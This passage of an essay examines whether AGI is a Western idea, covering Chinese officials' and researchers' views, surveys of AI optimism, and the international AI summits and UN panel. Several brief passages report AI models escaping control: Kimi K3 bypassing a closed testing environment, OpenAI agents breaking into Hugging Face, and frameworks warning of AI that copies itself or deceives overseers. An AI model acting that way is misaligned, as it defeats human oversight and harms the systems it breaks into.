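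The two officials disagree about China, and better evidence of what it is pursuing could settle their disagreement. Neither considers the judgment of anyone in Accra or Santiago, although a disaster on the scale both fear would kill people there too.

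## China: is AGI a Western idea?

China is the hardest case for the claim that AGI is a Western story. Foreign empires invaded it and took parts of its territory, a history its schools still teach every child, and its AI companies are the closest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. If Chinese founders or officials want AGI for reasons of their own, it is no longer only a Western goal, wherever it began. But if they are only trying to keep up with companies in California, the critics are right that AGI is still a Western goal as well as Western in origin.

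### The Chinese term for AGI

In the early 2000s, while Ben Goertzel was popularising "AGI", his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") for the same concept. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave this account in an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misread "GAI".

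Wang comes close to being a counterexample to the claim that AGI came from a single culture. He began work on a general reasoning system at Peking University in the 1980s, and he has his own definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are short. But he didn't work in isolation. He helped translate *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, an American book about minds and machines, into Chinese, and then took his doctorate under its author, Douglas Hofstadter.

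The meaning of the Chinese term matters because official documents use it. Hannas and Chang, who say they have studied thousands of Chinese texts on AI, report that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. CSET's own translators disagree. They chose "general purpose AI" when translating an interview by Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition.

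A 2023 article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, could support either side. It defined "general AI" (通用人工智能), a term the Party leadership had used after a meeting, by contrast with AI built for specific tasks. In *Does China care about AGI?*, the China analyst Kyle Chan (2026) takes this as a weaker idea than the American one. But the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively, which is close to what most researchers mean by AGI. Beijing's city government also published measures to promote general AI in 2023, but these mostly concern computing power, data and applications, and would read much the same without the word "general".

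Counting the documents that contain the term therefore proves little. How speakers describe AGI is better evidence. In 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, and said AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself.

### Does the state want it?

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that AGI is a goal of Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model surprised American companies in January 2025, has named AGI as its aim. But DeepSeek is a private company, so the paper's argument about the government relies mostly on evidence from Wuhan, an inland city of more than 13 million people.

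In 2021 a Chinese state research institute, the technology company Huawei and a development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". The following year Peking University led the creation of an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies. The institute's chief scientist said the simulator could also monitor the population's movements.

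The developers expect these projects to produce AGI through a repeating cycle. They put AI into the city's factories, hospitals and public services. The AI learns by acting in real or simulated surroundings, whereas most large models learn from stored text. The developers also give it values that guide what it explores, partly to protect the Party's priorities. As it improves, it can manage more of the city, which gives it more to learn from. China's main science funding body asked for such simulations in its 2025 guide to AGI research.

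This is good evidence that public money supports AGI research, but weaker evidence of a national race. Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, roughly that of 400 Nvidia H100 chips, when Elon Musk's xAI was installing 100,000 of them at one site in Memphis. Even the 30,000 petaflops projected for the whole city in 2025 would equal only about 30,000 H100s. Hannas and colleagues could answer that Wuhan's developers chose learning from experience partly because it might need less computing power. But a police force or planning office would want the simulator even if nobody there had heard of AGI, so we can't tell from the funding how strongly officials believe in AGI.

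Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI. They say most of its influential policy advisers regard current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough to reach AGI. The leadership has not made AGI a national target and wants AI to move the economy beyond cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

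Chan reaches a similar conclusion from policy documents. China's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing, and the recent "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI across the economy, doesn't mention it. He also says that a government racing to build AGI would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and stop its companies from giving away their best models. When he wrote in February 2026, Beijing had done none of these things.

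These signs would reveal a rush to build AGI but might not reveal a slower effort. A government that expected AGI in 2045 might sensibly build up its own chip industry before buying American chips, and let its companies publish their models in the meantime. So the evidence from Chan and from Hannas and colleagues is more compatible than their conclusions are. The Chinese state funds AGI research, much as it funds nuclear fusion research, while its economic policy is based on the assumption that AI will be useful long before AGI arrives.

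### Founders, engineers and officials in 2026

Chinese founders sound most like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin says he named his company, Moonshot, after its mission to reach AGI. By November 2026 the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes Chinese companies as convinced of AGI but not of the far more powerful AI that might follow it. Wu's speech shows that there are exceptions to the second claim.

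The founders and scientists differ from many Americans on how much it would matter to come second. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Beijing that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. People who share Yao's view can want AGI just as much without fearing, as Aschenbrenner does, that a few months' lead could decide a war.

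Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at Chinese laboratories consider an AI apocalypse a first-world problem. They think they are still months or more behind the Americans and that an existential threat is distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people in American laboratories may simply see more dangerous things. If so, Chinese engineers should become more worried as their models improve. This prediction may soon be tested, since in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a closed testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

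Other Chinese researchers are already worried. In July Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there that AI had always carried a risk of replacing humans and causing their extinction. The news site Guancha used the remark as its headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). In January the People's Daily had published a conversation with him titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why is the whole world paying attention to superintelligence?"

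Officials have moved in the same direction. In 2024 China's internet regulator published a safety framework acknowledging that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such an AI might suddenly become much more intelligent. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers took it for the journal's own view.

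Much of this language comes from Western writers. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Qiushi's website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026). Zhong retells Bostrom's story of a machine that covers the Earth with paperclips and cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control. The critics are therefore right that the argument came from the West. But Marxism, the Party's own doctrine, also came from the West, and few Chinese officials would call it a foreign story.

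Chinese officials who accept that AI is dangerous still reject American calls to slow its development. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks of AI, including one to the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). That same weekend, American AI executives were calling for a slower pace. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) reports that China Daily dismissed their calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Brian Tse, who runs the safety consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity or the car than to a "god-in-a-box" (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

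### Explanations from culture

Jan Krikke, a former correspondent in Japan, uses philosophy to explain why people who accept the same danger might be calmer about it. In an essay for Asia Times, he writes that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions treat intelligence as part of nature and technology as an extension of human order, so a thinking machine isn't a rival. In another essay there, he adds that the Chinese concept of *zhi*, or wisdom, depends on situations and relationships, whereas Western philosophers since Descartes have located intelligence inside an individual mind. He argues that Westerners therefore assume a clever machine will form goals, acquire a will and try to dominate. Films such as *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) dramatized this fear.

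The traditions Krikke names contain plenty of suspicion of machines, so a writer could use them just as confidently to explain why the Chinese are afraid of AI. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, an old gardener refuses a device that would make watering his plots much easier, because he believes that people who use cunning machines develop cunning hearts. In the *Liezi*, another Daoist classic, a craftsman shows a king an artificial man that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is ready to execute the craftsman, who quickly takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue.

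The fear also doesn't depend on Descartes's philosophy. Zhong agrees with Krikke that an AI system has no malice and is only completing its task. But Zhong concludes that a system with a fixed goal and enough tools is still dangerous, because hundreds of small, individually safe steps can add up to a result no designer imagined.

Some people object that such explanations stereotype China. Krikke's is flattering, but like the writers Said criticised, he explains from outside what a whole civilisation thinks. He attributes Chinese calm to trust in the social system's ability to coordinate, without any survey or interview to support it. The idea is also useful to the Chinese government. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, contrasted "clear-eyed" public discussion in China with American panic. That contrast exists partly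 because government censors remove much of what less calm Chinese people write.

Political explanations rely less on philosophy. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts China's 2017 plan, which promises "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", with the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights and the European Union's AI Act, which treat AI as a risk. But the article compares an industrial strategy with documents about rights, and strategies nearly always sound more hopeful. America's AI Action Plan promises "global dominance", while China has made companies censor their chatbots. The two countries would look more alike if the article compared their strategies and their rules separately.

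Bequelin (2026) writes in *Shooting the Suns* that China's rulers have long treated science as a means of developing the country and building the state. When Beijing opened a subway line to the public in 1984, the murals at one station celebrated paper, printing, the compass and gunpowder. This history explains how officials talk about science better than it explains public opinion.

### The last bus

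An essay in Asterisk offers an economic explanation of the public's enthusiasm. In the 1990s China exposed its state factories to the market and let many fail. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In one district of Shenyang, in the industrial northeast, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. They lost more than a wage, because a factory had also provided their housing, medical care, pensions and often their marriages. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in a decade.

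People learned from this that change was coming whether they liked it or not, and that those who failed to adapt would get the blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the present opportunity will be left behind for good. Learning English was the last bus around 2000, and learning to code was in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary courses on AI. In 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, although the government had warned that it was insecure.

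This explains the OpenClaw queues better than harmony does, because people who trusted the state to manage AI would have paid more attention to its warnings. It also explains how a country with youth unemployment close to 17% can welcome a technology that may replace workers. Americans have had mass layoffs too, but they can hope to stop the next ones, whereas nobody in Shenyang could vote on the layoffs there. Huang's *The China Shock in the AI Era* reports that Americans voted in November 2026 on 40 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, and that more than 70% of voters supported the restrictions in 30 of them.

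But a theory that treats enthusiasm as hidden fear can run into Balfour's problem. If it explains rushing to install OpenClaw as fear and refusing to install it as despair, no behaviour could count against it. Researchers could still check some of its predictions. If the theory is right, families who lost factory jobs should feel more pressure to adopt AI than families who prospered in the south, and many enthusiasts should answer no if asked, "Would you want this if nobody else had it?"

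### What the surveys ask

Asterisk quotes the surveys behind the idea of Chinese optimism. The first row of the table comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and the others from a 2025 study for the accounting firm KPMG.

| Survey answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more beneficial than harmful | over 85% | under 45% |
| Willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% |
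| Use AI intentionally | 88% | 48% |

The gap is large, but Indonesia and Thailand are on China's side of it. In Ipsos polls reported in the previous year's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents, 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Neither Confucianism nor the layoffs in Shenyang can explain the answers from Indonesia, where most people are Muslims. A third explanation would fit all three countries, which is that people whose lives improved quickly while new technology arrived expect more of the same. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and such people have probably gained most.

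American attitudes toward AI have changed too fast for a theory based on Descartes to explain. Huang cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to about 52% in 2026.

The survey questions also leave out most of what this dispute is about:

- They ask about AI products, which to most people means chatbots and phone apps. Someone who likes a translation app may never have thought about AGI, or may dread it.
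- They don't ask who benefits. The economist Huihua Nie compares the state-enterprise reforms of 1998 to surgery without which the patient would have died, and a worker who lost his job in them might agree that they were good for China.
- "Trust" can mean believing that an answer is accurate or believing that AI is an opportunity too important to miss.

Asterisk mentions another poll in which 95% were willing to accept AI and 49% expected it to replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% must have held both views, since only 5% were unwilling to accept AI. Neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" fully describes those people. AFP reporters found similarly mixed views in Shanghai. One woman who worked in pharmaceuticals wanted strict regulation because she thought no business would restrain itself, just as no driver would ask for "all red lights".

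### Anticolonial arguments for a Chinese AGI

In most of the cases so far, the memory of colonial rule has been a reason to distrust AGI, but in China it is more often a reason to build powerful AI. Chinese schools teach that Europeans and Japanese defeated the last imperial dynasty because it had missed the industrial revolution. The slogan for this lesson, "those who fall behind get beaten", adapts a remark Stalin made in 1931.

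The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu has turned the lesson into an argument about AGI. Zhu taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and he is also chief scientist of the institute that built Wuhan's simulator. In Yuan's interview, published in January 2025, he said that the competition over general AI was also a struggle for control of the narrative, and that a "U.S.-dominated narrative" held other countries back. He described how this works:

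1. Americans present vast amounts of data, computing power and chips as the only route to general AI.
2. People in other countries conclude that they can't compete, so they invest cautiously.
3. Investors put their money into American technology companies instead.
4. The money pays for further research, which widens the American lead and makes the story look true.

Later that month DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's and that it claimed to have trained cheaply. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. The fall suggests that investors had counted on a high barrier, which fits part of Zhu's account. But DeepSeek built the same kind of large language model as its American competitors, so its success didn't support the alternative Zhu recommends.

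Zhu's alternative is "small data, big tasks". He wants machines that notice for themselves what needs doing and act on values, as a child does. His institute has designed a test of abilities and values based on how psychologists assess infants. He talks of balancing "heart" and "logic", a pairing that recalls Neo-Confucian philosophy, and of creating "world-class technology through Chinese thought". Zhu should be a difficult case for critics who say that AGI comes from one culture, because he agrees with much of their argument against the American story but concludes that China should reach general AI by its own route.

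In Global Times (October 2026), a director at Fudan University in Shanghai makes the broader argument that AI has begun a third stage of "digital colonialism". The first stage was based on gaps in infrastructure, and the second on mobile internet and large platforms. In the third, "digital colonialism 3.0", a few Western countries own the chips, clouds and models, and poorer countries rent intelligence from them. The director's main evidence is the American order to promote AI exports, which had drawn 78 applications by July. Such dependence is a real danger, but the director presents China's AI as a public good for all humanity, much as OpenAI presents AGI in its charter.

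Dong Ting of Tsinghua University takes a more even-handed view in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), arguing that whoever defines the risks of AI gains "a new form of power". When Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, their companies become both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits their experience as regulators. Dong applies the argument to China too, describing its claim that safety is a global public good as a narrative that challenges Western dominance.

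Dong adds that risks can be real even though people construct the way they describe them, which avoids the genetic fallacy. Later events have weakened Dong's stronger claim that people now settle on a story first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. People could notice the attack on Hugging Face without a story, and Qiushi's website and OpenAI gave similar accounts of it.

The Chinese state also treats narratives as a security matter. Its 2025 safety framework warned that AI could help in "seizing discourse power", according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025). Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the head of a think tank linked to the intelligence services listed narratives, algorithms and data as sources of risk and proposed a national network of AI systems to detect threats. A government that monitors narratives can publish Dong's essay in China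 Daily and still prevent others from applying the same critique to Chinese rule.

That critique could draw on plenty of evidence, including from Xinjiang. The Chinese empire conquered the region, whose name means "new frontier", in the 1750s, and the present government has used cameras and software to police the region's Uyghur population. In 2020 the research group IPVM found a Huawei document about testing a face recognition system that could raise a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said the system had only been tested, not used in practice.

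### Chinese AI abroad

The Fudan author says that the credibility of China's alternative will depend on voluntary participation and measurable public benefits. These are fair standards for China's exports, some of which meet them better than others.

Zhou Li's essay on AI and world order, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), points out that the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own servers without a licence fee. Zhou says they cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models, sometimes less than a tenth. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

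A ministry that has downloaded a model can also keep using it if relations with Beijing go bad, which it can't do with a service that OpenAI runs on its own computers. But it still needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A ministry would need 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the model. Many governments would therefore have to rent access to the model, though they could choose among competing hosts. Another drawback is that Chinese open models often censor politically sensitive topics, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note. That hardly matters in a program that reads X-rays, but it could matter a great deal in one that teaches history.

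In 2018 Zimbabwe's government agreed to a face recognition programme with CloudWalk, a company from Guangzhou. CloudWalk was to receive images of Zimbabweans, which would help it improve its software on darker faces. It is unclear how much of the plan went ahead, but its terms match Couldry and Mejias's description of data colonialism more closely than most American examples do. A foreign company would take data from people in a former colony, use it to improve a product, and sell the product back to their government. The government took part voluntarily, but nobody had asked the people whose images CloudWalk was to receive.

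## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on AI, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. At the first, 28 countries warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration adopted at the fourth, which 90 countries have endorsed, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". India was the first host from the Global South, and its government wanted the summits to focus less on the dangers of frontier AI and more on what AI could do for people who had gone without it. But the warnings of catastrophe had already disappeared a year earlier, in Paris, which makes it harder to credit the postcolonial critique for their absence.

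### Four declarations

Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. A UK government press release (2023) described the participants as "leading AI nations" and the subject as frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions bias, privacy and human rights as well as catastrophic risk, and it welcomes policies that help developing countries build their own AI capacity. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries attending.

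On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, according to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed closer cooperation between governments and AI developers. All ten countries were rich, and they did not include China, India or any country in Africa or Latin America.

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed on a longer statement the next day. China signed neither. The hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the summit's original aim of safety, but the ministers' statement, reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024), is the most specific of these texts about danger. It names models that could help people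 make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit.

France organised the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, together with India. In the summit's statement, governments praised the earlier summits for their work on safety but didn't mention thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the one AI poses to reliable information. They wrote more about access, jobs, energy and the need to avoid "market concentration". Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, but The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not.

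India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later and organised it around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as skills, science and access to AI resources. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), comes closest to discussing danger in a section on secure and trusted AI, where the endorsers recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

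Counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ because the number kept rising and some reporters counted organisations as well as countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave a total of 88, made up of 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). On 31 May 2026, the ministry's list had 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

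| Summit | Who endorsed the text | On the gravest risks | On development and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "address the development gap" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | "severe risks" | Benefits "should be shared equitably" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nothing | "narrow the inequalities" |
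| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Nothing | "affordability of and access to AI resources" |

African participation grew slightly faster than total participation, but from a low base. Of Africa's 54 countries, three backed the Bletchley text, seven signed in Paris and twelve are on the New Delhi list. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list.

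### India's case for "impact"

Indian leaders mostly argued by pointing to what the summits had left out. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest. Millennium Post's *AI for All* quotes his IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying after the New Delhi summit that the world had accepted the aim of "democratising" AI resources so that they could reach everyone in society.

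Put together, the case that safety was a rich-country agenda goes roughly like this:

1. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models. A summit on the safety of those models gives most governments little to decide.
2. Nearly every country has clinics, farms and schools that AI could help, but many can't afford the computing power or have no models that work well in their languages.
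3. A summit that speaks for humanity should therefore start with who gets to use AI and what it does for them.

At Bletchley Park, Kenya and India signed a warning about frontier AI, but ten rich countries and ten companies discussed how to test it. The UN describes the same imbalance more generally. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

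It doesn't follow that only rich countries cared about safety. The ministers who warned at Seoul of models that deceive people and copy themselves included those of India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. (Whether poorer countries have reasons of their own to fear a catastrophe is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

Before its own meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals in every region. IT-Online reports that governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other types ranked safety first. This evidence is rough, because people who write to the UN about AI aren't a random sample and the published summary doesn't separate rich countries from poor ones. Still, the clearest division was between governments and everybody else, which is not what we would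 expect if safety were a rich-country agenda.

India also took up only half of the postcolonial critique. Critics such as Hao, and Muldoon and Wu, argue that AI companies extract labour and resources from poor countries and keep the profits. The New Delhi declaration discusses spreading AI to more people at length, but it doesn't mention what data labellers earn or who owns the companies. Its section on workers concerns retraining. It begins by calling AI "an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution", which implies the single path of progress that the Global Center on AI Governance rejects. India drew its guiding principles from Sanskrit ("welfare for all, happiness of all"), but the declaration's English sentence about sharing AI's benefits with humanity closely resembles OpenAI's charter.

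### Why the warnings disappeared

Governments began to drop the warnings before the Paris summit, which India co-organised, and the later summit in New Delhi, so India's reframing does not explain the change. In the Bletchley declaration, governments looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but they never held a second meeting under that name. At Seoul in May 2024, leaders already called the next meeting the AI Action Summit. Joe Biden was still president then, and the New Delhi summit was 21 months away, so neither Donald Trump nor India can explain why France took "safety" out of the title.

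French commercial interests are a better explanation. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment. A host seeking AI investment has a reason not to publish warnings about AI. India was in the same position a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the investment boost at $200 billion and called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

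But Britain wanted AI investment in 2023 too, and it had Google DeepMind in London. It could court investors and warn about AI at the same time because the companies were giving the same warning. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A host's commercial interests therefore don't always lead to the same kind of summit, and they explain the change only in combination with a shift in what the industry and its governments wanted to hear.

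American opposition to global rules explains best what happened between Paris and New Delhi. The United States refused the Paris text and endorsed the Indian one. Both are about access and development, so the inclusive framing can't have been what made the difference. The contents differ in other ways:

- In Paris, governments wanted to avoid market concentration. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention it, although the concentration of AI in a few foreign companies is a central complaint of postcolonial critics.
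- The declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris all refer to human rights. The one from New Delhi doesn't.
- The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. In New Delhi, governments left out both, although the UN had appointed the panel only a week earlier.

That appointment shows that Washington would not have signed a declaration that let the UN dictate AI governance. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to AP (2026). By 21 February the United States had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which imposes nothing on its signatories.

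Britain is a useful check on this explanation. It declined to sign the Paris statement, saying that it would sign only what was in its national interest and that the statement dealt too lightly with national security. The New Delhi text goes hardly any further on security, with only a line that it remains important to understand the "potential security aspects" of AI, yet Britain endorsed it. The United States' decision to sign explains Britain's endorsement better than the content of the text does.

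The General Assembly could appoint its panel without American consent, but a summit host that wants the United States to sign a declaration has to write something it will accept. France kept the passages on market concentration and the UN, and lost two important signatures. India secured both with a thinner text, though it may have had its own motives for some of the omissions, since its government dislikes foreign comment on its human rights record. Historians could settle the matter if they obtained drafts showing who requested each deletion.

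The UN panel's work gives another reason to doubt that inclusiveness drove the warnings out of the summits. The panel's 40 members come from every region, yet its first report, published in July 2026, treats loss of control over AI as a serious danger. The comparison is imperfect because the panel consists of independent experts, while the summits bring together governments with industries to promote. But that difference also suggests that those interests, rather than the inclusive framing, were the cause.

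Safety research continued after the word "safety" disappeared from the summit declarations. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. He and his colleagues published one full edition before the Paris summit and another before New Delhi. Both editions discussed biological weapons and deceptive models, which neither summit's declaration mentioned.

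### Access and sovereignty

Many governments want access to AI as part of a larger aim called AI sovereignty, which means a country's control over the computing power, data, models and rules its use of AI depends on. Fortune reports that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would show middle powers how to shape AI and keep its benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

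They start far behind. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* cites estimates in the panel's report that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. That leaves 10% for the other 191 UN members, an average of about 0.05% each. The American share is more than 1,400 times that. India does better than most. Its government offers researchers and start-ups about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices, but that is well under half the number xAI was installing at one site in Memphis in 2024.

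The New Delhi declaration addresses this mainly through a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the endorsers "take note of" as a voluntary framework. The charter is meant to widen access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. But access can conflict with control. If a foreign company gives every Indian student a free chatbot, access rises immediately, but the company still decides what the chatbot will answer and can start charging for it. A country that insists on its own chips and models keeps control but may wait years for anything as good. Countries face the same choice with the complete packages that the United States now offers to export (described in the section on American policy).

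Open models, which a government can download and keep, are a partial solution. Song Haitao, who directs an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN panel, recommended them to the Global South at the July meeting. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he said that developing countries generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their safety and help set standards, and that the rise of AI agents has widened the gap. He also praised China for helping to close it. The advice suits China's model makers, but the gap he describes is real. It also makes safety and access hard to separate, because a health ministry that can't audit a model can't tell whether it is safe for patients, however cheaply it got the model.

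The word "sovereignty" is popular partly because it commits nobody to a policy. The endorsers in New Delhi promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". A week earlier, the American delegation had objected to the UN panel "with sovereignty in mind", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). One side hoped to depend less on American technology, while the American side hoped to keep it free of international rules.

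At the same session, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, asked for something more definite, the "fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". The New Delhi declaration is generous about resources, but it doesn't offer the share in decisions that the delegate demanded.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The two UN bodies come closer to meeting that demand. The General Assembly created them in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and publishes a report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where every government has an equal seat.

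The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after three of its agencies and offices reviewed them. Two members are American and two are Chinese. The United States objected that the selection was opaque and that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. It is hard to judge from outside whether the selection was opaque. Government influence would be a more serious problem if the panel could make rules, but the panel can only report on what researchers have found.

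The members wrote their preliminary report in three months and published it on 1 July 2026. It covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the report's central dilemma: governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio, a co-chair, said that scientists can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

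The other chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, is more concerned that humanity is on course to miss the gains AI promises, because "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Her objection is closer to Hao's than to anything in the four declarations, since she blames the way the industry works and doesn't expect wider access to fix it. Both chairs' concerns fit easily into one report, which suggests that governments don't have to choose between safety and impact.

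The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. More than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries attended, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, urged governments not to wait for all 193 members to agree on a common framework. A proposed UN fund for AI still had no budget. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

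### Seats without power

Attendance is a poor measure of influence. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Baerbock was asked that week how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 countries was almost impossible. The summits face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Every government that joins a consensus can weaken it, and a government with no AI industry has little to offer in return for stronger terms.

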